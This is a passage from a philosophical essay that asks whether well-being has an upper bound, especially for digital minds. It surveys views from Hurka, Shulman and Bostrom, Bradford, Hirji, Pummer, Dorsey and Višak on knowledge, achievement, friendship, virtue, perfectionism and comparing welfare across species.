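Arithmetic alone contains infinitely many truths, so there will always be more to learn. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth about the whole numbers. But infinitely many truths may belong to finitely many kinds, in which case the value of knowledge still has an upper bound.

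The limit therefore depends on how we sort truths into kinds. Hurka says this division isn't found in nature but reflects a judgement that variety is valuable, or that knowing two propositions is hardly better than knowing one if the same facts make both true. These two ideas lead to very different limits. If truths share a kind only when the same facts make them true, there are about as many kinds as there are separate facts, and no human mind would get near the limit. If they share a kind whenever they concern a similar topic, which is how Hurka sorts them when he explains why Newton's unification of falling bodies and planetary orbits was so illuminating, there are far fewer kinds, and a learned person may have covered a fair share of them.

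Sorting knowledge by separate facts has the awkward consequence that each grain of sand on a beach counts as a separate fact. Hurka recalls that Nozick, interviewing him for a job at Harvard, asked whether it is intrinsically good to know how many grains of sand there are on Coney Island beach. Hurka now thinks such knowledge has minimal value, so acquiring it is almost always a waste of effort.

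Effort may not be an obstacle for a digital mind with a vast memory. It could store the position of every grain of sand on every beach and gain a minimal amount of value from each. This is no more convincing as an example of a superbly good life than the mind with a billion satisfied desires about the number of stars. Precision raises the same problem. Hurka thinks it is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know only that the figure lies between 8 and 12, perhaps because the exact figure implies many narrower truths. Unless the value of added precision is discounted, a mind could improve its life for ever by working out more decimal places.

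One could instead deny that trivial truths have any value. Hurka objects that any threshold of significance would make a huge number of truths just below it worth less together than a single truth just above it. With a threshold, people might also eventually know every truth worth knowing.

An objective-list theorist who wants to avoid an upper bound on well-being without relying on trivial truths, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach, needs an endless supply of new kinds of truth that are each worth knowing. Mathematics is the best candidate. Mathematicians have repeatedly developed subjects that nobody could have described a century earlier, and there is no obvious reason why this must stop. But whether new subjects would still differ enough to count as new kinds after millions of fields is a judgement about value, and human experience gives almost no guidance on it.

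A person may run out of useful ways to spend money on knowledge before running out of truths to learn. *Event Summary* (Moore 2024) reports that Hurka, in his third lecture, suggested that many valuable kinds of knowledge and achievement don't take vast resources, so extra resources may do less and less for them. That is plausible for humans, since a billionaire and a schoolteacher have similar brains and can read the same library books. It is less plausible for a mind that can buy more hardware to think faster or remember more. For such a mind, the returns on resources may stay high until the value of knowledge levels off.

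### Satiable goods and the duty to pursue more

Raz, who compared a happy person to a perfectly round circle, distinguished satiable from insatiable principles. A person can completely meet the demands of a *satiable* principle, but can always satisfy an insatiable one to a higher degree (Edward, 2022, *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*). Raz thought that the principle of making people happy is satiable and that the principle of maximising pleasure is not. He also held that all the fundamental principles of morality and politics are satiable.

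Edward doubts that Raz can maintain this. In later work Raz imagined a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two others, but not all five. Raz argued that there is reason to save all five and that saving three comes closer to doing what reason requires. Edward objects that the lifeguard cannot completely meet this demand, so demands of reason need not be satiable. But saving all five would completely meet the demand, and the lifeguard might have managed that with a colleague on duty. A demand can be satiable in Raz's sense even when a particular person cannot satisfy it, just as well-being can have a maximum that some people cannot reach.

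In his paper on satisficing, Hurka distinguishes two ways a good might be satiable. It is *conceptually* satiable if a person can have so much of it that having more is impossible. It is *normatively* satiable if beyond some point nobody has a duty to provide more. Hurka thinks happiness is normatively but not conceptually satiable. Suppose you have had a good lunch and would enjoy a chocolate bar available free nearby. Fetching it would make you slightly happier, but you do nothing wrong if you don't.

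Hurka thinks objective goods aren't satiable in either sense. If the duty to develop one's talents stopped at a reasonable standard, a Bach or an Einstein could meet it with a small effort and would have no duty to do more. Hurka finds this unacceptable even if we ignore what their work does for others. He also points out that nobody's ideal is to be "at least two thirds of all that you can be".

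Hurka may be right about the duty, but a person can have a duty to get as much as possible of something that has an upper limit. If each truth of a kind is worth half as much as the one before, the eleventh is worth 1/1,024 of a unit, so someone with a duty to maximise would usually do better to start on a different subject. Their duty would still apply, though an observer might think they had learned enough of the old subject. If there were no new subjects left, they would have to go back and learn the twelfth truth.

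Likewise, a duty to benefit someone can end before further benefits stop adding value. If Raz is right that people owe one another only enough to be happy, a digital mind that is already happy might have no claim on anyone for more, even if its life could still become far better. Einstein's further work seems important because it would have added a good deal, which suggests that the value of knowledge hasn't levelled off at his level. But his case gives us very little evidence about whether it levels off for a mind that already knows almost everything of every kind.

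### Achievement as a tree of goals

Hurka measures achievement in the same way as knowledge, but with means in place of explanations. Competently achieving a goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements are worth 7 units, but seven arranged in a tree, with one goal achieved through two others and each of those through two more, are worth 17. Goals can also vary in scope, though people cannot affect everything they can know about, such as distant stars.

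Shulman and Bostrom's case for superhuman achievement rests on an earlier version of this account, from *Games and the Good* (2006). They credit it to both Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, but the two wrote separate halves of the paper, and Tasioulas disagrees with the account. He thinks the main good in playing a game is play, not achievement, and he rejects the idea that an achievement's value depends only on its structure.

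In his half of the argument, Hurka holds that the value of an achievement depends little on whether its goal is worth anything. A golfer's aim of getting a ball into a hole in the ground is trivial, and the rules forbid walking over and dropping it in. Hurka borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". If people are right to admire great golfers and chess players, the value must lie in the complexity of what they do to reach the goal.

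Given such an account, Shulman and Bostrom find it easy to conceive of digital "super-achievers" that "relentlessly pursue ever-more elaborate projects" and never lose motivation or let their attention drift. Such projects require great reliability. If the final goal of a ten-level plan depends on all 1,022 others, and each of those succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of reaching the final step is about 36%. At 99.99% the chance is about 90%. An error rate that is hardly noticeable in everyday tasks therefore makes very elaborate projects impractical for humans, and a machine might well have a lower error rate.

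Constancy of purpose would also add value. Hurka thinks that a goal's value at any time should reflect everything a person does for it over the years, not only what they are doing for it that day. Suppose someone following the three-level plan works on one bottom goal and one middle goal at a time. If only the current means counted, the final goal would be worth 3 units at each stage, but on Hurka's view it is worth 7 throughout. So a mind that could pursue one project for centuries would gain a kind of value that humans get only in small amounts.

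But the discount on knowledge also applies to elaborate projects. Hurka considers an assembly-line worker who makes thousands of movements to earn a day's pay. Simply counting the movements would make this a magnificent achievement, which it plainly isn't, because they are nearly all alike. Hurka therefore gives more weight to the kinds of means than to their number. With halving, a plan of a million steps that uses twenty kinds of means is worth about as much as the twenty-level tree of truths, and a plan of a billion steps with the same twenty kinds is worth scarcely more.

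Simplicity also seems to have value. We admire the person who finds the short proof, and padding a plan with extra steps doesn't obviously improve it. Hurka suggests that a single act also gains value by serving several goals at once, as when characters in Henry James's novels convey precise information in words that spare each other's feelings. He admits that he doesn't know exactly how to combine this with the value of complexity. He also can't dismiss needless steps as worthless, because every game consists of them.

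Achievement is harder to exhaust than knowledge because people can invent goals, whereas they have to discover truths. Someone can always design a game that demands a skill nobody has needed before. But achievements with worthwhile results could run out. Hurka holds that an activity is better in itself if it produces something good, which is why Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Garry Kasparov. In Suits's imagined utopia, where pressing a button grows food and cures disease, people could imitate the work of farmers and doctors as a game, but they could not feed or cure anybody who would otherwise have gone without. A population of super-achievers that solved every serious problem would also have only games left to play, though those games might be very good.

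### Difficulty as effort

Gwen Bradford's rival account makes ability much less of an advantage. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that achievements are valuable because they are difficult, and that difficulty is good because overcoming it exercises the will, a characteristic human capacity. Difficulty here means effort, so how difficult a task is depends on who attempts it.

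*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) describes the case Bradford uses to support this. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, whereas Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's novel is clearly the greater achievement, and the only difference between the two novels is how hard they were to write.

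If that is right, a mind that finds everything easy achieves very little. A digital mind might prove a deep theorem as easily as a person ties a shoelace, and the proof would then be no more of an achievement for the mind than the tied shoelace is for the person. The qualities that Shulman and Bostrom give their super-achievers may even reduce what they achieve, since a mind whose motivation never flags has less to overcome.

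This doesn't impose a ceiling, because nobody can solve every problem easily. An able mind could take on problems hard enough to strain it, or an engineer could build a mind that finds ordinary tasks exhausting. On Bradford's account, the second mind achieves as much as the first with fewer resources, which makes building it look like another suspiciously easy way to produce well-being.

Whether effort has a maximum depends on how one measures it. Hirji mentions that Hasko von Kriegstein distinguishes percentage-effort from absolute effort and thinks that both make an achievement greater. Percentage-effort is the share of one's capacity for effort in use, so it can't exceed 100%, and a human in the last mile of a marathon may be close to that. Absolute effort has no such limit, and a bigger mind might exert more of it. On either measure, a limit on intensity wouldn't cap total effort over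 time, because a person can keep up the effort for longer.

Hurka objects that Bradford's account makes it pointless to get better at things. Skill lets people do the same things with less effort, or more complex things with the same effort, and neither counts as an improvement if effort is all that matters. On her account, a violinist who can play the hardest pieces without strain would do better to give up the violin and struggle with something new. Bradford can credit him with the years of practice, but surely the performance is an achievement as well. She objects to measuring achievement by complexity, because holding a conversation in English is extremely complex and nobody calls it an achievement. Hurka replies that it is a significant achievement, which we overlook only because nearly everyone can do it.

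The reply about skill seems decisive against the view that effort alone makes an achievement valuable. It doesn't show that effort is irrelevant, and Hurka allows that there may be value in a disabled person's managing to tie a shoelace. If complexity and effort both matter, a very able mind has an advantage in complexity but not in effort.

Von Kriegstein adds a kind of difficulty that doesn't vary from person to person, measured by how likely an adult with average abilities would be to fail. This explains why a record-breaking runner achieves more than a casual runner who tries equally hard. But a probability can't go above 1, and an average adult would almost certainly fail to prove either a famous open theorem or one a thousand times harder. Measured this way, difficulty levels off at about the point where the best humans already are, and superhuman feats would add next to nothing. This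 seems more likely to be a defect in the measure than a sign that all such feats are equally impressive.

### Reaching the limit of one's ability

Hirji accepts that effort can be valuable but denies that achievement always requires it. In an example adapted from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England with equal talent for poetry. William gets schooling, freedom and time, and writes masterpieces. Judith gets chores and an unwanted marriage, and manages some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort were what mattered, Judith's achievement could be greater than William's, and greater than it would have been had she been free to write well. Hirji thinks this misses what is tragic about her life, which is that she never got to exercise most of her talent, even though she exercised her will to a high degree.

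Hirji proposes that an achievement is a competently caused result that "tests the limit of an agent's perfectionist capacity". These capacities include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and probably the will. Sometimes reaching the limit takes great effort. At other times a lack of effort is evidence that the agent has reached it, as with the violinist, whose ease shows how far he has developed his skill. The closer an activity comes to the limit, the greater the achievement.

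On this account, the value of any one achievement has a maximum, and humans can reach it. Hirji compares two songwriters, the brilliant Taylor and the mediocre Katy, who both write the best songs they can. Their achievements are equally valuable because both have fully expressed their abilities. If so, a digital mind's superhuman gift wouldn't make its achievement more valuable than Taylor's. The digital mind could do better than her only by having more capacities to exercise or by reaching its limits more often.

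Hirji is writing about the value of achievements and leaves open how this bears on well-being. If we read the account as a theory of well-being, its ceiling is too easy to reach, like that of the share view of desires. Someone who does everything they can reaches it even if they can do very little. Suppose that an illness in infancy had left Judith with hardly any talent for poetry, and that she later wrote the best verses she could, which were poor. As far as poetry goes, Hirji's account would make her as great an achiever as William, and we would have no reason to regret the illness. Judith's original case doesn't raise this difficulty, because she had talent that went to waste.

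## Friendship, virtue and how the goods on a list combine

Friendship and moral virtue look more likely than knowledge to have a limit. A person can always learn something else, but time for friends is limited, and it is hard to see how anyone could behave better than faultlessly. Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless expect that digital minds could surpass humans in both. Even if one good on a list has a limit, whether the well-being from the whole list has one depends on how the goods combine.

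### How many friends, how close and for how long

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to a few components, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of past interaction. Engineers could then reassemble these in the most efficient form, so that digital minds had more and closer friends than humans do and kept them for far longer.

Running a mind faster does little to increase the number of close friends it can have. A person with 100 waking hours a week can spend ten hours with each of ten friends. A mind that runs a thousand times faster, among equally fast friends, has 100,000 waking hours in a calendar week, so it could spend ten hours with each of 10,000 friends. But that week would feel like about nineteen years to the mind, and it would see each friend for only ten hours in that time. To have 10,000 close friends, it would need to hold many conversations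 at once or have a memory so good that friendships survived the gaps.

It is harder to be loyal to many friends than to talk with many. If each friend urgently needs help on one day a year, someone with ten friends must help one about every five weeks, while someone with 10,000 must help 27 a day. A digital mind could answer them all by sending copies of itself. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that an exact copy may be a new person, in which case the help would come from someone else. Copying your best friend 999 times raises the same doubt, because each copy would remember your shared past but might be a different person whom you had never met.

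If loyalty and understanding have a maximum, so does closeness. Nobody can be more loyal than a person who would never betray a friend, or understand a friend better than completely. But there is more to understand in some friends than in others, so the maximum might be higher for friendships between larger minds.

### Caring about a particular person

Whether friendship can be rebuilt from parts depends on what makes it valuable. Hurka gives the fullest answer in *Value and Friendship* (2006). He holds that the central good in friendship is caring about the good and bad things in a friend's life, such as her happiness, knowledge and success. Enjoying her company is less central, since two people can find each other funny without caring about each other.

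For Hurka, friendship is also partial. Your friend's happiness has more value from your point of view than a stranger's, because you and your friend have a history of doing good together. Two people who had only read about each other in the newspaper would not be friends, however much they cared. So an engineer couldn't create an old friendship by implanting false memories in two new minds, though minds that ran fast could build up a real history quickly.

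T. M. Scanlon observed that betraying a friend to make several new ones wouldn't show how much a person valued friendship. Hurka can explain this because a possible friend has no history with you yet, so your present friendship counts for more, although a sufficiently better one could outweigh it. Scanlon's point is a good objection to treating friends as replaceable suppliers of loyalty and understanding. But it sets no upper bound, because a mind could refuse to swap any friend for a better one and still have more friends than any human.

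The weight of a shared history has to level off. If it grew in proportion to the friendship's length, after enough millions of years a friend's headache would matter more, from your point of view, than a stranger's death.

Hurka adds that caring about something good is always worth less than the thing itself, perhaps a constant fraction such as a quarter. This has a surprising consequence for the limit. Suppose Ann and Ben are friends, and each has 100 units of other goods. Leave aside the extra weight that comes from partiality. Ann's caring about Ben's 100 units is worth 25. Her caring is a good in her life, so Ben's caring about that is worth another 6.25, and so on. Each ends up with

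100 + 25 + 6.25 + … = 133.3

In a circle of five friends, each person cares about four others. If each person gains a quarter of each friend's well-being, every round of gains is as large as the one before, which gives 100 + 100 + 100 + … without end. Five good friends are not infinitely well off, so a constant fraction for every friend can't be right.

Limited attention can cap what friendship adds to well-being. If each person has 100 units of other goods and has to divide their caring among their friends, so that all of it together adds at most half of one friend's well-being, then each person's total well-being can't exceed 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200, however many friends they have. If each person had 1,000 units of other goods, the limit would be 2,000. So on this account, friendship has an upper bound only if the other goods do.

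### Whether faultlessness is the most virtue there can be

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that begins life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right. It remains "impeccably sinless", whereas every adult human has a record of wrongdoing.

Being sinless doesn't take much virtue, whether virtue is measured by the share of occasions on which someone acts rightly or by the number of wrongs they commit. On the first measure, this sinless mind is at the maximum of 1, but a person who acts rightly nineteen times out of twenty is already at 0.95, so sinlessness would be a small improvement. The second measure puts the ceiling at zero, as antifrustrationism does with frustrated desires, and a mind that existed for one second and did nothing would reach it too.

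Circumstances also seem to matter, since people often admire someone more for staying honest in poverty than in comfort. If resisting temptation adds to virtue, perfect motivation is a disadvantage, just as ease is on Bradford's account of achievement. An Aristotelian would answer that someone with no wish to steal is more virtuous than someone who has to fight the wish. But courage requires danger, so even a sinless mind that had never faced any would have had no chance to be brave.

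Being responsible for more people could increase someone's virtue without limit. According to Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014), virtue consists in caring appropriately about good and bad things, and the value of caring depends on its object. If caring can have up to half the value of its object, someone who works to give another person ten units of pleasure gains up to five units of virtue. A mind that cared appropriately for each of ten billion people would then have far more virtue than a village doctor who cared just as well for her patients.

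But this also implies that a compassionate nurse is more virtuous in a town with plague than in a healthy one, because there is more suffering to care about. Hurka holds that compassion is never as good as the suffering is bad, so the plague makes the world worse. It could still raise the nurse's well-being, though, since it is the patients who suffer. One could reply that virtue is a readiness to care, which the nurse has in both towns. But readiness can be complete, so virtue would again have a maximum, and the doctor may be as virtuous as the mind that looks after billions.

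Superhuman virtue might also add little to the welfare of the one who has it. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good*, a reply to Hurka, defends the Aristotelian view that virtue contributes to a person's welfare but can't be reduced to it. If much of virtue's value is separate from welfare, the sinless mind could be much better than we are without having much more welfare.

### Adding, multiplying and balancing

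People can agree on a list of goods and still disagree about how those goods combine. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue as the goods. He takes no position on whether they count equally, or whether a good life must include some of them no matter how much it has of the others.

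These choices decide whether the list has a ceiling. Suppose that friendship can't go above 10 and that someone already at 10 increases their knowledge from 10 to 1,000. The table shows how their well-being changes under six rules. Each rule has its own scale, so only the changes along a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Knowledge 10 | Knowledge 1,000 | Limit as knowledge grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two | 20 | 1,010 | none |
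| Multiply them | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| Take the higher | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| Take the lower | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add their square roots | 6.3 | 34.8 | none |
| Twice the product, divided by the sum | 10 | 19.8 | 20 |

With addition, one unbounded good is enough to make well-being unbounded. If the lower score decides, one bounded good is enough to bound everything.

Taking the higher score suits people who think the best life is specialised, a view Hurka considers as plausible at first sight as the view that a life should be well rounded. The last two rules both favour balance, because each makes an extra unit of a good worth more, relative to the other good, the less one has of it. Only one of them has a ceiling, so a good life could require balance whether or not well-being has a limit.

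Addition makes a friendless scholar with 1,000 units of knowledge fifty times as well off as someone with 10 units of each good. Multiplication gives the scholar a score of zero, but it still lets enough knowledge make up for having very little friendship, since 0.1 × 1,000 equals 10 × 10. Taking the lower score allows no such compensation, so someone whose friendships are at 10 and whose knowledge is at 11 would gain nothing from any discovery, however important. Under this rule, adding another good to the list, such as appreciation of music, could also give an otherwise excellent life a low score because the person has no ear for music.

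Taking the lower score also requires a way to compare amounts of different goods. Hurka notes that the units for each good are arbitrary. If we measured knowledge in units ten times as large, the person with 10 of friendship and 11 of knowledge would have only 1.1 of knowledge. That would now be their lower score, so discoveries would help them after all. Multiplication avoids this problem, since changing the unit changes every product by the same factor.

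*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss balance. A mind that never tired of one good might have no reason to move on to another, and could end up with very little of the rest. An engineer could probably prevent that by giving the mind a taste for variety. But that would not help if balance required friendship to increase along with knowledge and friendship had a limit in principle. The last rule in the table seems the most believable version, because under it more knowledge always adds something. A person with 10 of each good could then become at most twice as well off. But the rule requires humans to be already at the top of the scale for friendship, which is the hardest part to believe.

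### Pummer's lopsided lives

An argument about pain gives list theorists a different reason to accept a limit. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) considers lives that are rich in goods such as knowledge and friendship but terrible to experience. He proposes that if a life contains no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, its well-being can't go above some finite level, no matter how much of the other goods it contains.

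It is hard to explain why the limit applies only to painful lives. Suppose the critical amount of pain is a million units. One pleasureless life contains exactly that much, and another contains a pinprick less. Both then gain the same ever larger amounts of knowledge and friendship. Well-being in the first life can't pass the limit. If well-being in the second can rise without end, a single pinprick makes an arbitrarily large difference to how well someone fares, which Pummer finds very hard to believe.

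He doesn't think calling the critical amount vague helps much. On one leading theory of vagueness, there is an exact cut-off that we can't know. On another, there is certainly some cut-off, but no fact about where it is. Either way, some pinprick makes the enormous difference. Requiring a minimum of pleasure as well as a maximum of pain only changes where the jump occurs.

A list theorist could instead hold that no life can contain unlimited knowledge or friendship. Pummer replies that a life could if it lasted long enough or ran fast enough. Pain does not always prevent a life from containing these goods either, since a very long life might have all its pain in the first half and all its knowledge in the second.

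The remaining option is that a life can contain unlimited amounts of these goods but that their *contribution* to well-being levels off. In Pummer's illustration, four painless lives have the same amount of pleasure, and the other goods can contribute at most 1,000. Going from 5 units of those goods to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999, but going from 500 units to 20 million raises it only from 999.99 to 999.999. He thinks it implausible that the second increase should matter so little when the first matters so much.

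A list theorist who already accepts that the thousandth truth of a kind adds almost nothing may not be troubled. If the 20 million units are mostly more of the same, such a theorist would expect them to add little. Their small contribution is harder to accept if they include new sciences and new friends.

Even if the contribution of the other goods levels off, well-being as a whole may not, because pleasure is also on the list and Pummer's constraint sets no limit on it. If the other goods could contribute at most ten times as much as a life's pleasure, for example, that limit would rise with pleasure. Pummer takes the difficulty as evidence for hedonism, which easily satisfies the constraint and puts no ceiling on well-being.

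There may be a less drastic solution. Pummer also considers a version of the constraint that applies only to lives with severe pain at every moment, and finds it even harder to deny. Suppose that goods other than pleasure can contribute at most 10 units in any hour. A life without pleasure and with 10 or more units of pain in every hour then never rises above zero, however long it lasts. With 9.99 units of pain, a life can gain at most a hundredth of a unit an hour, so there is no sudden jump. This gives up the original constraint, because a life with a year of torture and ten thousand good but joyless years could score very highly. That seems acceptable, and because the limit applies to each hour, the total can still grow.

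### Goods that count only when someone wants or enjoys them

Hybrid theories respond to joyless lives differently, by denying that knowledge and similar goods are worth much to someone who takes no interest in them. Parfit suggested that the good for a person might be having knowledge, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Shelly Kagan explores a similar view, that being well off consists in enjoying objective goods. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) calls hybrid theories *radical* if they hold that neither the good nor the attitude has any value alone, and *moderate* if they hold that each may have some value but the combination is worth more than its parts.

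The attitude has to be about the good in question. Someone who eats chocolate while reading a poem that bores them isn't enjoying poetry.

Whether a hybrid theory sets an upper bound on well-being depends on how it combines the attitude with the good. If any enjoyment at all makes knowledge count in full, someone with 1,000 units of knowledge goes from 0 to 1,000 units of well-being as soon as they enjoy it slightly, which is the kind of jump Pummer objects to. If well-being is the amount of knowledge multiplied by how fully the person enjoys it, on a scale from 0 to 1, the jump disappears and there is still no upper bound. But if well-being equals the lower of knowledge and enjoyment, it cannot exceed the person's capacity for enjoyment. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012) argues that the mathematically simplest theory with several components fails, and favours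 a more complicated one.

Hybrid theories rule out the easiest ways of making a digital mind well off. A mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars gets what it wants, but it has no knowledge, friendship or achievement to enjoy. On a radical version of these theories, a mind that proves great theorems without caring about them also gains nothing. But hybrid theories would not stop an engineer from building a mind that loves mathematics and is extremely good at it.

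Hurka doubts that the interest matters so much. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money, and would count blades of grass if it paid better. Woods enjoys the sunshine, the walk and the rest of his life, but takes no pleasure in the golf itself. A radical hybrid theory implies that his golf adds no more to his life than counting grass would. Hurka thinks that Woods would benefit from playing superbly, and would benefit more if he also loved the game. If that is right, the indifferent theorem-prover also benefits from its theorems, provided that it can fare well or badly at all.

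## Flourishing relative to a kind, and comparisons between kinds

Perfectionism, unlike a bare list of goods, offers a reason why superb golf would benefit a player who takes no interest in it. According to the view, as Dorsey (2024) formulates it in *Prudential Perfectionism*, the good for an *x* is flourishing as an *x*, which means developing the characteristic capacities of an *x* and exercising them excellently. Catching birds is good for Dorsey's cat and success in a project is good for Dorsey, because one is a cat and the other a human being.

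The formula seems to set a maximum on well-being. If a cat stalks, plays and raises its kittens as well as any cat could, it can't do better as a cat, and if doing well as a cat is all there is to its well-being, it can't do better at all. The same would be true of a perfect human. But there may be no perfect members of a kind, and a being at the top of its own kind might still be worse off than a being of another kind.

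### Whether a nature can be perfect

Perfectionism implies a maximum level of well-being if the capacities that matter can be fully realized, as health can, and no maximum if they can always be improved, as running speed can. A dog with no illness or injury is completely healthy, but however fast a dog runs, it could in principle run faster.

Hurka's *Perfectionism* treats them like running. A good life develops the properties that make up human nature "to a high degree", and a higher degree is always possible. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), explains how Hurka derives the value of knowledge from this. Theoretical rationality is one of the essential human capacities, and a person exercises it to a high degree by truly and justifiably believing many things that are related in complex ways. This account sets no number of beliefs that would be enough. The discount on further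 truths of the same kind did produce a ceiling, but it came from a judgement about variety, not from human nature.

Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionism values skilful reasoning whether or not it leads to knowledge. Someone who reasons flawlessly from misleading evidence ends up with false beliefs, yet has exercised reason just as well as someone luckier. Von Kriegstein counts this against perfectionism because most people think the Wright brothers' success was better than an equally determined and competent failure would have been.

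The objection also affects the upper bound on well-being. Believing exactly what one's evidence supports is a standard that can be fully met, like health, and a medieval farmer with very little evidence could in principle meet it. If the beliefs must also be true and numerous, the farmer is far below a modern physicist, who may be far below a larger mind.

Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, includes success in the definition of flourishing. Each basic capacity has a formal aim, a standard of success implicit in using it. Theoretical reason aims at a comprehensive, deep and unified model that explains the world, and practical reason aims at competently achieving worthwhile ends that fit together. A being flourishes when it realises these aims "to a sufficient degree", and it can keep doing better beyond that threshold. The aim of theoretical reason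 may still have an upper limit, understanding everything, but humans are so far below it that it would hardly constrain a better mind.

### Which kind counts

Everyone belongs to many kinds. Dorsey is a human being, a philosopher, a biped and a Kansas City Royals fan, and nobody thinks that his good is to flourish as a Royals fan. Traditional perfectionists choose the human kind. On that choice, too many things count as good, since humans characteristically start fires and have sex in every season, and neither seems good for someone who doesn't care for it. A stricter list of human capacities leaves out some things that do seem good. In P. G. Wodehouse's *Right Ho, Jeeves*, Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat, which seems to do him good though it exercises none of the capacities that perfectionists prize.

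The choice also looks arbitrary. Dorsey imagines that Neanderthals never died out and now live among us. They are as intelligent and articulate as we are and share our institutions and friendships, but they cannot have children with us. On the traditional view, what is good for them is fundamentally different from what is good for us, which Dorsey finds absurd.

Dorsey's own candidate for the relevant kind is *valuer*. A valuer flourishes to the extent that it coherently and appropriately values things for its own sake and those things come about. Kauppinen similarly focuses on the capacities that define who a being is, which in adult humans include reason and the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Both proposals would put Neanderthals in the same kind as us, along with any digital mind that reasons, feels and values things for its own sake.

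A ceiling for valuers would therefore apply to both humans and such digital minds. But "to the extent that" is ambiguous in the same way as "satisfying desires", so perfectionism faces the same problem as desire-satisfaction theory. If the phrase refers to the share of one's values that are realized, a person with modest values who realizes all of them is at the top, and no digital valuer could do better. If it refers to the total amount realized, there is no top.

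### One theory for every subject

Invariabilism, the view that the same theory of well-being is true of every subject, seems to conflict with the idea that each kind has its own good. In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) grants that the opposite view is natural, because there are so many subjects and they differ so greatly, but argues that these differences don't support that view and that accepting invariabilism rules out many current theories of well-being.

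Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a reason to agree. The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that unimpeded flying is good for birds, but this leaves open why it is good for them and not for fish. If the reason is that birds need to fly in order to feed, mate and escape, flying is only a means, and the real goods may be ones that fish share, such as satisfying desires and avoiding pain. Simply repeating that flying is good for birds does not explain the difference.

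A perfectionist can answer that flying exercises a bird's nature. But that answer applies one principle to birds and fish alike, so it is itself invariabilist. Invariabilism rules out a perfectionism meant only for humans and paired with an unrelated theory for cats, but not Dorsey's general formula.

However, using the same formula for every kind doesn't put them all on the same scale. A school could decide that every pupil's result is the mark in their best subject without settling whether 80 in French is as good as 80 in physics. Similarly, the formula doesn't settle how a perfect cat compares with a perfect human.

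### Separate scales

Flourishing may not be comparable across kinds, because flourishing as a cat and flourishing as a human are different things. A digital mind of a new kind would then have its own scale too.

Animal scientists already face a similar problem when they compare welfare across species. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, Browning (2023) describes a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. Scientists can measure how well each animal is doing on its own scale, from its worst state to its best, but they have no formula for converting one scale into another, as they do for inches and centimetres.

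Browning illustrates the difficulty with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose both get crayfish, and Paddy's calls and heart rate add up to a response of 200 while Sneezy's add up to 100. These measurements are consistent with Paddy enjoying the crayfish more, but also with Sneezy enjoying them just as much and showing it less.

Browning's problem is about evidence, since the otters' feelings may well have comparable intensities that nobody can observe. Kind-relative flourishing poses a deeper problem, because there may be no common quantity, even a hidden one, that the cat has more or less of than the human. If so, a digital mind can't fare vastly better than a human, but only because there is no fact about how their well-being compares, not because its well-being has an upper bound.

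The view that well-being can never be compared across kinds is hard to accept, though, because a flourishing mouse is surely better off than a human under torture. A defender could allow comparisons between good and bad lives and refuse only to rank good lives of different kinds. Even this seems doubtful, since most people would readily say that the luckiest person they know is better off than a flourishing oyster.

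### A happy mouse and a happy human

Another answer is that full flourishing counts the same whatever the kind. Višak (2022) makes the fullest case for something close to this in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, arguing that welfare subjects of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities. A subject's capacity for welfare is the range between the worst and the best it could fare. According to Faria's (2024) review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Višak holds that a contented mouse can in principle fare as well as a contented human.

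Višak argues against philosophers such as Shelly Kagan, who holds that animals with greater cognitive capacities can be better off because they can have friendships and achievements. Višak asks why an animal that is solitary by nature should be worse off than a social animal for having no relationships. A contested list of goods can't settle this by itself.

Višak argues that equal capacity fits how animal scientists think. One of their standard frameworks, the "five freedoms", emphasises freedom from harm and the ability to respond to challenges, and doesn't imply that a mouse that has these is missing something. Višak also thinks that equal capacity fits most theories of well-being. Whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, fulfilled needs or self-fulfilment, a satisfied pig can in principle be as well off as a satisfied human. For desires, this is true on the share view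 but not on the balance view, because a pig with few desires can't score as high on balance as a human with many equally strong ones can.

Višak's last argument is that the capacity for pleasure evolved to help animals choose among the actions open to them, and that pleasure is temporary and relative to those options. On this view, a mouse choosing between seeds and a human choosing between careers need the same kind of signal, so their hedonic capacities are probably the same. This shows that a clever animal doesn't need a wider range of feeling, but it doesn't show that all animals have the same range.

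Schukraft uses evolution to reach a different result. Pain has to be strong enough to teach an animal what to avoid, but very intense pain is distracting. Since a less clever animal probably needs a stronger signal to learn the same lesson, humans might on average feel the least intense pain of any animal. Schukraft presents this as a point about the pain animals typically feel, not their capacity for it, but it suggests that a shared evolutionary function needn't lead to equally intense feelings.

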